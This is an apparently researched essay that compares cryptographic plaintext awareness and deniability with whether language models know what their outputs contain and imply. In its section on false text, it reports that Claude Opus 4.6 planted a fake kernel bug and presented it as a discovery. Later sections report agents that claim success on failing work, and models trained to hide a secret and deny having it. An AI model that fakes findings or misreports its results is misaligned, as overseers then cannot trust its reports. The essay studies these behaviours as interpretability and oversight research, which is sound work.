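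PA1 isn't enough to handle such a ciphertext. Damgård's scheme is PA1 under the DHK assumption, but it is malleable. Bob can therefore alter Carol's ciphertext and send Alice a valid one whose key neither he nor the extractor can find.

Di Raimondo and colleagues account for interception by giving Bob eavesdropped messages as an extra input at the start. They prove that SKEME is deniable if its encryption is PA2 and IND-CPA secure, as Cramer–Shoup is under its assumptions. Ostrev thinks they used PA2 to try to handle the many keys, and objects that PA2 also covers only one key pair. He suspects that a multi-user PA2 would be a different property, since it would also have to stop Bob from turning a ciphertext for Carol into one for Alice.

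PA2 doesn't cover a Bob who forwards Carol's ciphertext unchanged, because its definition doesn't allow the creator to submit a ciphertext that it received. In this case, a simulator can reply with a tag under a made-up key. If a judge has only the ciphertext and this tag, the judge can't tell that the key is wrong, because the encryption is IND-CCA2 secure.

But Carol would notice, because she knows the real key. Suppose she is the judge. She encrypts a key k under Alice's public key, gives Bob the ciphertext and keeps k to herself. Bob forwards the ciphertext to Alice and brings back her tag. Carol finds that the tag is correct under k. Bob never had k, so she knows Alice replied. Plaintext awareness doesn't help Alice here, because Bob doesn't know the key. The definition of deniability avoids this case by assuming a judge who sees the evidence only afterwards. *Composability and On-Line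 Deniability of Authentication* studies the harder problem of a judge who deals with Bob during the exchange.

A chip in Bob's own device can have much the same effect as Carol. *Circumventing Cryptographic Deniability with Remote Attestation* (2019) describes a working prototype for the Signal messaging app that uses Intel's SGX, a protected area of the processor that can certify which software it is running. Bob can then produce a transcript that convinces anyone able to check the chip's certificate, even a journalist who doesn't trust him. Alice can't detect this. The proofs for SKEME assume that a simulator can rerun everything on Bob's side, but Bob can't make the chip certify a conversation that never took place.

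### Signal and post-quantum exchanges

People had widely assumed that Signal was deniable, but Vatandas, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Deniability of the Signal Protocol*, found no formal proof of this. They studied X3DH, the handshake that Signal used to set up conversations, and a simpler version called 3DH.

The session key is the hard part of a 3DH exchange to fake. Alice and Bob send only random-looking group elements and no tags, but part of the key comes from raising Bob's value Y to Alice's long-term secret exponent a. If Bob chose y and sent Y = g^y, he can compute the same number by raising Alice's public value g^a to the power y. If he copied Y from someone else, neither he nor a simulator has an obvious way to compute it.

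This is again the question of the unknown ciphertext. DHK doesn't settle it, because Bob sends only Y, not a pair. A proof needs a further assumption about what Bob must know, and Vatandas and colleagues say their proof requires strong assumptions about the groups in which the protocol runs. They also prove that if the handshake is deniable, so is the rest of the conversation.

Signal has since replaced X3DH with PQXDH, which adds protection against quantum computers. Katsumata, Niot and colleagues criticize earlier analyses in *Comprehensive Deniability Analysis of Signal Handshake Protocols* for using models tailored to individual protocols, which obscured what each protocol guaranteed and made comparisons difficult. Two protocols with proofs of deniability may therefore offer different protection.

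Some recent designs avoid knowledge assumptions by changing who makes the ciphertext. *AmphiKey* (2025), a protocol for electricity grids, has a deniable mode in which the tag depends on fresh keys sent to the receiver and on a random number that the receiver chose. To fake a session, the receiver can play the sender and generate those keys himself. He doesn't need to extract anything, because the sender never decrypts a ciphertext that he made. The bound on the judge's advantage is the sum of three terms:

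- an IND-CCA2 attacker's advantage against a post-quantum method for sending keys
- an IND-CCA2 attacker's advantage against a Diffie–Hellman method for sending keys
- the advantage of an attacker against the functions that derive keys and compute tags.

In this setting, then, IND-CCA2 security does take the place of plaintext awareness.

*HDKEM* (2026) uses ring signatures, which show that someone in a group signed a message but not who. If the group is Alice and Bob, Bob can produce a signature that could have come from Alice. The simulator gets Bob's signing key and any secret he shares with Alice, and makes up Alice's temporary values. Someone with neither signing key couldn't produce the signature, so it still shows that Alice or Bob took part.

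With ring signatures in general, deniability depends on whether Bob knows his own secret key. If he publishes a key that someone else made for him and never learns the secret half, he can't have signed anything, so a signature from the group must be Alice's. Key registration, as in the 2003 scheme, would prevent this.

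## Whether a language model knows the content of what it writes

A language model, like the adversary that creates a ciphertext, is an algorithm that outputs strings. People ask whether the model knows what its output contains, just as cryptographers asked about the adversary. Nobody seems to have applied plaintext awareness to this question, so the comparison below draws on experiments that AI researchers ran for other purposes.

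Those researchers had already posed a similar problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which imagines a model that predicts what a camera will show. If someone tampers with the camera, the predicted footage may look fine even though the model has information that something is wrong. The problem is to get the model to report that information. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains why training the model on questions that people can already answer may fail. As long as the truth and what people believe agree, the training rewards reporting either one equally. Computational PA2 has a related weakness, since it accepts an extractor whose wrong answers nobody can detect.

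### Matching the parts

A language model writes by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next word and sampling one. Its weights are the numbers fixed in training. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes, layer by layer, for a particular text. The sampling seed determines the random choices. Someone who has the weights, the prompt and the seed can rerun the model and recover every activation, much as an extractor with a creator's coins can rerun the creator.

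| Plaintext awareness | Language model |
|---|---|
| ciphertext creator | the model |
| ciphertext | the text it writes |
| plaintext | the answer to a fixed question about the text |
| secret key | the tester's answer key |
| extractor's view | weights, activations and sampling seed |

The plaintext is the hardest part of the definition to match in a language model. The secret key determines exactly one message for each valid ciphertext, but an ordinary sentence has no single hidden message. The tester therefore has to choose a question in advance and already know the answer. Suppose a model gives hints about a secret word without stating it. The hint corresponds to the ciphertext, the question is "Which word?", and whoever trained the model knows the answer.

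A candidate definition starts with a question q, a collection of prompts and a class of extractors, such as all programs below a certain size. The tester draws a prompt p at random and runs the model. Let y be the text, v the view of the run and a the correct answer. The model knows the answer by a margin δ if some extractor E in the class, chosen before the test, satisfies

Pr[E(v, p, y, q) = a] − Pr[E′(p, y, q) = a] ≥ δ

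for every E′ in the same class. E′ reads the prompt and the text but sees nothing of the run. If E is right 85% of the time and the best E′ is right 42% of the time, the margin is 43 percentage points.

The formula keeps two requirements from cryptography. First, the extractor must see how the model produced the text, because extracting the content from the text alone gives no evidence about the writer. Second, the extractor must be unable to work out the content by itself, as the OAEP extractor could when it had time to factor the modulus. Since ordinary prose isn't encrypted, the formula subtracts whatever a reader of the same strength could have learned from the text alone.

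The definition can't be used to determine whether a model knows content that is plain to any reader, which is most of what language models write. If a model writes that Paris is the capital of France, every competent reader can say which city the sentence is about, so the margin is zero whether or not the model knows this.

A test also has to include text that the model merely copied. The 1998 definition used an encryption oracle to give the adversary ciphertexts it hadn't made, and a prompt can do the same for a language model. Suppose the model copies a coded message from its prompt, and the extractor has a codebook that the model has never seen. The model can't know the message. If the extractor returns the message, it recovered the copied string from the activations and decoded it without the model's help. E′ could use the same codebook on the text, so the extractor would have no margin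 over E′.

### One algorithm instead of a whole scheme

The most serious problem with the comparison is that plaintext awareness is a property of a whole encryption scheme, covering every efficient creator as the keys grow, while a claim about a language model concerns one program of one size. The model has no key length to increase, so "efficient" and "negligible" have no meaning here, and a tester can only report the extractor's size and how often it is right. Bellare and Rogaway stated exact bounds of this kind for particular key lengths, but their bounds held for every creator. A success rate for a language model applies only to the model and prompts tested.

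Fixing the algorithm also makes trivial extractors possible. If a model always hints at "gold", a one-line program that prints "gold" is a perfect extractor. Cryptographers avoid this by drawing the unknown value at random. A tester can do something similar by putting a fresh secret in each prompt, or by fixing the extractor first and then training many models with different secrets.

The tester's job is easier in one respect, because the tester has the program and can build an extractor and try it. A cryptographer has to show that an extractor exists for programs nobody has seen, which may require something like the DHK assumption. But if the tester's extractor fails, that proves little, because a different one might succeed. Cryptographers can rule out every efficient extractor by assuming that some problem is hard, but no comparable assumption exists for the activations of a neural network.

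### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while refusing to reveal it. There were three kinds of secret:

- **A word.** These "Taboo" models give hints about "gold", "moon" or "flag" but never state the word, which appears in neither their training text nor their prompts.
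- **An instruction.** The model receives an ordinary question along with a second instruction in Base64, a standard way of writing data in letters and digits. It follows both but doesn't reveal the second.
- **The user's gender.** The model gives answers that suit one gender and denies having any information about it.

Cywiński and colleagues first checked that the models used their secrets. When a Taboo model could hint at any word, its hints pointed to the secret word about as clearly as those of an ordinary model that had the word in its prompt.

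A smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret. In the baseline condition, it received only the prompt and the reply. In other conditions, it also received words or short descriptions taken from the secret-keeper's activations. One method, the logit lens, takes activations from a middle layer and applies the model's final step, which normally turns the last layer's activations into predictions of the next word. Another looks for words whose stored vectors resemble the activations. A third uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activations down into features that people can often describe. As a control, the researchers took the same readouts from the original model, before it had a secret.

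| Secret | Prompt and reply only | With the best readout | Same readout, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 42.1 | 85.1 | 29.9 |
| Instruction | 23.7 | 48.8 | 27.4 |
| Gender | 51.8 | 85.4 | 50.0 |

The figures for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses. The figure for the instruction is a score out of 100, given by another model, for how similar the best of five guesses was to the real instruction. The best readout was the comparison with word vectors for the word and the gender, and the feature descriptions for the instruction. Choosing the best readout after seeing the results inflates the figures somewhat, since the other readouts for gender reached only 56% to 68%.

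The clearest case is the user's gender. Cywiński and colleagues chose questions for which it rarely matters, so the auditor did no better than chance from the text alone. The original model's activations didn't help either, so the information the extractor recovered must have come from the secret-keeper's training.

The 43-point margin for the secret word is harder to interpret because it depends on the auditor's skill at word games. One training hint for "gold" mentions an element whose abbreviation is also Australia's country code. The auditor was a small model with four billion weights. A stronger one would presumably solve more hints from the text alone, since the researchers had checked that the training hints were good enough to identify the word. With a strong enough class of extractors, the margin could shrink to almost nothing without any change in the model. The control is more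 informative, because readouts from the original model made the auditor worse, which means the improvement came from something specific to the secret-keeper.

In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models almost entirely on material about the secret, which left traces in the activations and made the readouts for the word look unrealistically good. They corrected this in the published version by mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation.

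The researchers ran a second set of tests in which the prompt demanded the secret outright and the model usually refused. For the secret word, the best readout then raised the auditor's score only from 1.1% to 4.1%. The researchers attribute this to the model's ability to refuse without using the word. A refusal, like an invalid ciphertext, contains no message, so the low score doesn't count against the claim that the model knows what its hints are about.

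The most successful methods didn't use activations. One started the model's reply with "My secret is:" and let the model continue. Another had the model write the user's next message as a guess at the secret. Both scored over 95% for the instruction and the gender, but no more than 7% for the word.

Both methods resemble an extractor, which resets a prover and continues the conversation differently. But they don't show that the secret played any part in the original reply. A model that has to complete "My secret is:" might decode the Base64 instruction only then. This still counts as knowledge in the cryptographic sense, as it did with g^(x+1).

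### Extractors that may work out the answer themselves

Researchers often train a probe, a small program that predicts some property of a text from a model's activations. The activations contain much information about the words the model has processed, so a strong probe may recover the text and work out the answer itself. In that case, its success doesn't show that the model knew the answer. A weak probe can't do this, but it may miss information that the model stores in a complicated form. Proofs of plaintext awareness avoid this problem because secrecy limits what even a strong extractor can work out. With language models, the tester has to choose how strong a probe to use and justify the choice.

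*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses a very strong extractor. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model trained further to take activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. The researchers scale each activation vector to the same length as the oracle's own activation at a placeholder word, then add the two together. The oracle's training set had about a million examples, none from a model with a secret, and included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and the task of predicting the words just before or after a stretch of activations.

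They tested the oracles on secret-keepers of the same three kinds, using prompts that demanded the secret. For the word, an oracle was right 21% of the time across 20 models, compared with 4% for the best earlier readout. It can't have found the word by reconstructing the text, because the text didn't contain it. If all the words were different, an oracle that always gave the same answer would have been right for one model in 20, or 5%. The oracle was therefore getting some information about the word, though not reliably. For gender, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 87% for the best earlier readout.

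The result for the encoded instruction is less convincing. The oracle scored 59% and the best earlier readout 52%. Base64 has no key, so anyone can turn Z29sZA== back into "gold". This secret can therefore be recovered from the prompt alone, although Karvonen and colleagues state that none of them can. Cywiński and colleagues deliberately used an auditor that couldn't decode Base64. The oracle, however, was built from the same 70-billion-weight model as the secret-keeper, and that model has some ability to decode Base64 even before training. The oracle might have recovered the encoded string from the activations and decoded it.

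The oracle did better with activations from the whole prompt than from a single position. This could be because it was reconstructing the string, or because the secret-keeper had spread the decoded instruction over several positions. Researchers could have the secret-keeper's original model copy a message in a code that only the oracle had learned, which would help to show whether oracles can decode text they reconstruct from activations.

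Karvonen and colleagues were aware of the general problem, known as text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text and answers from that. In the yes-or-no exercises, they mostly gave the oracle activations from a single position, because many of the questions can be answered from reconstructed text when the oracle gets activations from the whole sequence. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives text inversion as a reason activation oracles are hard to evaluate, since an oracle that relies on it can do as well as one that truly reads the activations.

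One way around the problem is to ask about facts that the text doesn't contain. Following a design by Li and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues made up 100 people and gave each a favourite food, a country of origin and four other attributes. They shuffled the attributes so that a name gave no clue to the rest. After training a model on 500 short texts about each person, they gave it only the words "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle about the person. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

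The open models were right more than 80% of the time when the researchers asked them directly, so the oracles missed most of what the models could say. But when the researchers turned the same facts into yes-or-no questions, the models' accuracy fell to about 55%, close to chance, and two of the oracles did better on these questions than the models whose activations they read. Whether a model counts as knowing a fact can therefore depend on the form of the question, which is a good reason to specify the question in the definition.

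A plaintext extractor must also reject a string that contains no valid message. Activation oracles aren't trained to express uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues found that the oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. An oracle might therefore give a fluent account of a copied string that the model had never interpreted.

### A weaker extractor, and a test of use

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a much simpler extractor, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. For each layer ℓ, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations at one position t would affect the final layer at that position and all later ones. They averaged the effects over a thousand prompts to get a single matrix:

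J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h stands for the activations and t′ for any position from t onwards. Multiplying a layer's activations by this matrix and applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words. These are the words that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later.

The lens is a fixed matrix, which can't decode Base64 or do a calculation with several steps, so there is less doubt that the model did this work itself. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to compute (4 + 17) · 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 first, then 42 about eight layers later, and finally 49. But the lens can only return single words or word fragments, so it couldn't return a whole secret instruction. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which matters because the main experiments used Anthropic's closed models.

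The researchers also tested whether the models use what the lens finds. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" component of the activations with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

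The researchers swapped the answers directly to check whether the "ant" component simply contained a trace of the number 6. This swap took effect later in the network than swapping the animals, so the model had used the animal before it computed the number of legs. Plaintext awareness doesn't require the creator of a ciphertext to use the message in this way.

Another experiment had the model copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the lens's top word was "orange". When the side task was to evaluate 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". The target words almost never appeared without such an instruction, so the lens wasn't just reading the copied sentence. But the margin in the candidate definition would be small here, because anyone who sees the instruction can guess "orange" or work out the seven. The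 lens is too simple to do the arithmetic itself, which is evidence that the model did it.

This is not quite the copying test the definition calls for, because the content in question came from the instruction, not the copied text. Comparing two questions about the same passage comes closer. The passage stopped where the next word had to be an adjective. When the model was asked for the next word, it supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the readout. When it was asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared in the readout at three positions in the passage. The readout for the same text therefore depended on the model's task.

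The same example shows that a model can use information that the lens misses, and the researchers confirmed this with line lengths. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Replacing any lengths in the forties with lengths in the sixties made no difference. When the researchers asked for the line length, the numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. An extractor's failure to find something is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know it.

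The lens can also make the opposite error, finding something that is present in the activations but that the model isn't using for the task. When the model continued a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout, but replacing it with "French" didn't affect the continuation, which stayed in Spanish. The same replacement did change the answer when the model was asked which language the passage was in.

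### Whether a model knows that its text is false

For people who rely on language models, the most useful question with a fixed answer may be whether a statement is true. In one test before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in an operating-system kernel and decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" at the moment of this decision, and "fake" before the model wrote anything about deception. This suggests that the model had the relevant information as it wrote. But one transcript can't show how often "fake" also appears when a model reports a real bug, and the strength of the evidence depends on that rate.

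Karvonen and colleagues tried something similar with ordinary errors. They had the open model Qwen3-8B describe the film *Her*, and three of the 14 details it gave were wrong. An activation oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, including two of the mistakes. The researchers called this test anecdotal and didn't pursue it, partly because asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well. Both methods also needed someone who already knew which details were wrong, and nobody has that knowledge in the camera problem that Christiano and colleagues posed.

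## Whether a language model knows what follows from what it writes

A valid ciphertext has one plaintext, but a program or an argument has infinitely many consequences. Even a short program has some behavior on every possible input, and no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it ever stops running. Someone who relies on a model's code usually cares about a few consequences, such as whether the code will delete the wrong files. The candidate definition for content compares an extractor that sees the model's run with one that sees only the prompt and the text, and it works badly for such questions.

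### The same number from two sources

Suppose a model picks two large primes in its private reasoning, multiplies them and writes down only the product. Another model finds the same number in its prompt and copies it. The outputs are identical, but only the first model knows the factors, because an extractor can read them from the record of its run. An extractor for the second model would have to factor the number, which is infeasible if the primes are large enough.

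The candidate definition classifies both cases correctly. For the first model, the extractor with the record is nearly always correct and the one without it almost never is, so the margin is close to 100 percentage points. For the second, neither extractor succeeds, so the margin is zero. Because factoring is hard, even a strong reader can't make up for the missing record.

Most consequences are easier to work out. Anyone who has the product can quickly compute its last digit or its remainder on division by 97, and can use the Miller–Rabin test to show that it isn't prime without finding a factor. By the standard under which an algorithm knows g^(x+1), the model that only copied the number knows all of this, as well as the 300th digit of the number's square.

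The candidate definition errs in the other direction, because it can miss things the model did compute. The margin is zero for anything a reader can work out from the text, as with the sentence about Paris. For example, it is zero for a bug that any competent reviewer would spot, even if the model also computed that the bug was there.

### A budget for the extractor

One possible repair is to drop the comparison with a reader and limit the extractor's work instead. The model then knows the answer a to a question q within budget B if some extractor E, chosen before the test, takes at most B steps and satisfies

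Pr[E(v, p, y, q) = a] ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is a small allowance for error and v, p and y mean what they did in the candidate definition.

This gives sensible results at the extremes. Reading two primes out of a record takes few steps, and factoring a number with hundreds of digits would exceed any realistic budget. In between, the result depends on B. Suppose a model copies the number 3233, which is 53 times 61. An extractor that tries the primes in order finds 53 on its 16th division, so the model knows the factors if the budget is 20 divisions but not if it is 10. An extractor with a built-in table of factors needs only one lookup, so the tester also has to limit the extractor's size. The wording of the question matters too, because "Does 53 divide 3233?" takes a single division.

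Cryptographers don't have to set a fixed number of operations, because they ask only whether the work grows polynomially with the length of the key. Polynomial-time steps can also be chained. If one fact can be derived from the output in polynomial time, and a second from the first, then the second can be derived from the output in polynomial time. This can fail under a fixed budget. If each step takes 600 operations and the budget is 1,000, the model knows the first fact but not the second, although it would know the second if it had written down the first.

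A budget equal to the computation used to write the text has the flaw that padding an answer with filler would increase what the model is counted as knowing, though such a budget may seem less arbitrary.

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, suggest a criterion that needs no budget. If a model recommends a plan because it believes the plan has certain consequences, they want it to report those consequences. The criterion covers consequences that influenced the model's choice, and the experiment with "spider" and "ant" tested for this kind of influence in a simple case. But the criterion leaves out anything the model never considered, which may include a security hole in its code.

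### Flaws that the author can't locate

Barnes and Christiano were studying debate, a method in which two AI systems defend different answers to a question and a human judges between them. The judge can't assess the whole argument, so the debaters narrow their disagreement to a small step that the judge can check. The goal was a way to learn "anything that a machine learning model knows". In the experiments, people played the debaters and argued about physics problems.

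The experiments showed that a dishonest debater can often construct an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal flaw that neither side can find. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit product of two primes. The honest debater says that it has prime factors and supports this with a primality test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but not which one. Someone who could always tell which half of a range contained the smaller factor could keep halving the range and find the factor in about 1,024 steps.

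The dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either, though it can know that its argument fails. An extractor with a complete record of how the debater built the argument could determine that the conclusion is false, because a quick test shows this, but it couldn't identify the wrong step.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to defeat a judge, because the two arguments look so different. They worry more about a general recipe that worked on their physics questions. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argues that the subclaim is true and supports their answer, and then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand, so the argument almost certainly contains a false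 claim, but the debater has no idea which one.

Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano give two honest argument trees, each less than half complete at about 30 steps. If an argument has 60 independent steps that must all hold, and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge should be only about 55% sure of the conclusion. An expert may reach the answer in far fewer steps by using concepts the judge lacks. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that is short for an AI can likewise be infeasibly long in a form that a human can judge.

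### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which nobody has to find the flaw in an argument. The prover, Alice, answers a question and breaks her argument into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. She earns a reward if Bob's next probabilities show that she was right. After the last round, a human judges a small claim directly.

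Alice gains little from an argument whose flaw she can't locate. Suppose she makes ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither she nor Bob, the other player, can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his error falls to about one point.

One of two assumptions needed to guarantee an honest Alice a reward is that she can correctly answer every subquestion that may come up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a sense in which an AI "knows" the answer. Unlike extraction, this sense of knowing depends on what Alice replies when asked, and it has a built-in budget because her strategy must belong to a fixed set.

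The second assumption is stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ · ε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, the claim that most studies found this is stable with ρ = 4. At least a quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to make the claim false, so if each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim is false at most 4% of the time. An argument with 100 steps that must all hold has ρ = 100, so an error rate of 1% per step could make it fail every time.

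With d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly every question that meets the two assumptions. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average reward to at most

Pr[Alice's answer is right]/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more work. Stability isn't needed for this second bound, so the protocol still discourages false arguments when the assumption fails. The cost falls on true arguments that depend on many delicate steps, which the protocol rejects because it can't distinguish them from false ones. It therefore doesn't recover the long honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wanted a judge to be able to trust. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check.

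They describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but the bound on it grows in proportion to 2^(3q)/η². If ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/256, so η has to be smaller than that. With q = 10 and η = 1/1,024, that factor alone is 2^50. The proof also constructs Bob by a procedure that consults the true answers at every step, so nobody can run that procedure on a hard question. As with the extractors of 2004, the theorem shows that a suitable algorithm exists for each opponent, but training would have to find it.

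An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who joined the paper for its 2026 revision found the error and corrected the definition.

### Asking a model about its own output

Experimenters usually test what a model knows about its own text by asking it. This makes the model its own extractor, limited to one more answer.

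An early study, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could answer questions about text they had written. In one experiment, the models wrote an article from a summary and then had to pick the best summary of that article from a list. Human checkers had approved every article used. The models often chose wrongly, and people did better on the same questions. The study assumed, without testing, that people would do better still on text they had written themselves.

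In another experiment, the two models either wrote an answer or selected one from several candidates. On 10 of 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at writing and lost to them at selecting. The result depended heavily on the wrong options. On one summarisation task, GPT-4 always chose correctly when the wrong options were obviously wrong, but did so 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

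Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, compared explaining a concept with using it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met given constraints, and 40% of the time to edit an example as asked. It misclassified examples about 27% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. (The published figure for classification is 0.55, because the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 equal to chance.)

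They called this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme, so it could produce the information it had needed to avoid the mistake.

To see how common such contradictions are, the researchers had models write an example or a non-example of a concept, then showed each model its own output in a separate session and asked which it was. After undoing the same doubling, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%. In a second test, models that had answered an exam question correctly were given follow-up questions, which they answered, sometimes with deliberate mistakes, and then graded their own answers. o3-mini's grade differed from the expected one about a third of the time, so its consistency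 in the first test didn't carry over to the second.

Mancoridis and colleagues point out that each disagreement means either the answer or the grading was wrong. It doesn't show which, and both could be wrong even when they agree. The models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

### Faults that a model finds when asked

More recent studies look at code and proofs, where errors are easier to establish. *Broken by Default* (2026) used Z3, a program that proves logical statements, to identify security vulnerabilities in code written by language models. When asked for a security review of 89 of the vulnerable pieces of code, the models that had written them flagged 70 (78.7%). The paper concludes that the models had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it while writing.

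This is plausible, but a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%, so we also need the false-alarm rate to interpret the figure. The request also gave away part of the answer by telling the model what kind of fault to look for. The model may have worked out the vulnerability only during the review, as the copying model might work out that its number isn't prime.

Sometimes a much smaller prompt is enough. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct an error in their own answer that they would correct if someone else presented it. The benchmark's measure of this blind spot averaged 64.5% and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Models corrected more of their errors when forced to continue with a word such as "But" or "However", so the paper describes the ability as latent rather than absent.

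A model can even write a wrong answer when it assigns the right one a higher probability. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) notes that a code model may write a bug instead of a more probable fix because it samples its output. If it gives the fix a 60% probability and the bug 40%, it will write the bug two times in five.

The clearest evidence of unused knowledge comes from agents, which are models that run programs and read the results. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 failed attempts at coding tasks. In at least 43 of them, the agent's own test output named a test that also failed in the final grading, and the agent's last mention of that test still reported a failure. In these cases, an extractor would only need to search the record for the test's name.

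### Faults that survive the review

In other cases, the agent's record contains no such warning. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* also counts 184 failures in which the agent claimed success after its last tests passed. In 93 of these, the passing tests were the project's own, so the agent had some reason for its confidence.

Tests that agents write for themselves can be poor evidence that their code is correct. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) studied 249 failed programs for finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures behave under load. In 55% of them, the agent had both omitted relevant cases and relied on general consistency checks that a wrong program can pass. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to a program in stages. When an agent's own last test passed, the stage passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, or 24.5% if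 the previous stage had failed. After a failed stage, agents failed to notice the earlier errors 94.9% of the time.

Agents also misjudge their chances of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports true success rates of 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 27% for Opus 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and all three overestimated their rates. In one example, the estimated chance of success was 72% before an agent had written any code and rose to 78% while it worked.

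A model's review of its own proofs has similar limits. *QED* (2026) describes a system for proving open problems in mathematics that first had the same model write and check proofs in separate sessions. The model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, which *QED* attributes to the checker sharing the prover's habits of reasoning. In *Discover and Prove* (2026), self-checking reduced computational errors in number theory and algebra from nine to four. In combinatorics, where models often misread the problem or invented conditions, it did little about the misreadings. A model can usually recognise an arithmetic slip on a second look, but if it repeats a misreading during the review, it will judge the proof against the wrong problem.

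Models seem to be lenient when they grade any proof, not just their own. *QEDBENCH* (2026) had models grade university-level proofs and found that any preference for proofs from their own model family was negligible compared with their general leniency. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared evaluators with others of similar ability, which reduced the measured self-preference by about 89% for mathematics and coding. Some preference remained, particularly on a broad multiple-choice test, but most of the original effect came from evaluators' uncertainty about which answer was right. This suggests that when a model passes its own faulty proof, it often can't recognise the same fault in other proofs either.

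Even then, a failed review shows only that one question, at one budget, didn't bring out the answer. Training or a different prompt might. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained small models to check their own solutions, and they became much more accurate at it and better at checking other models' solutions. But the training changed the models, so the improvement doesn't show whether the originals lacked the knowledge to find their mistakes or had it and didn't use it.
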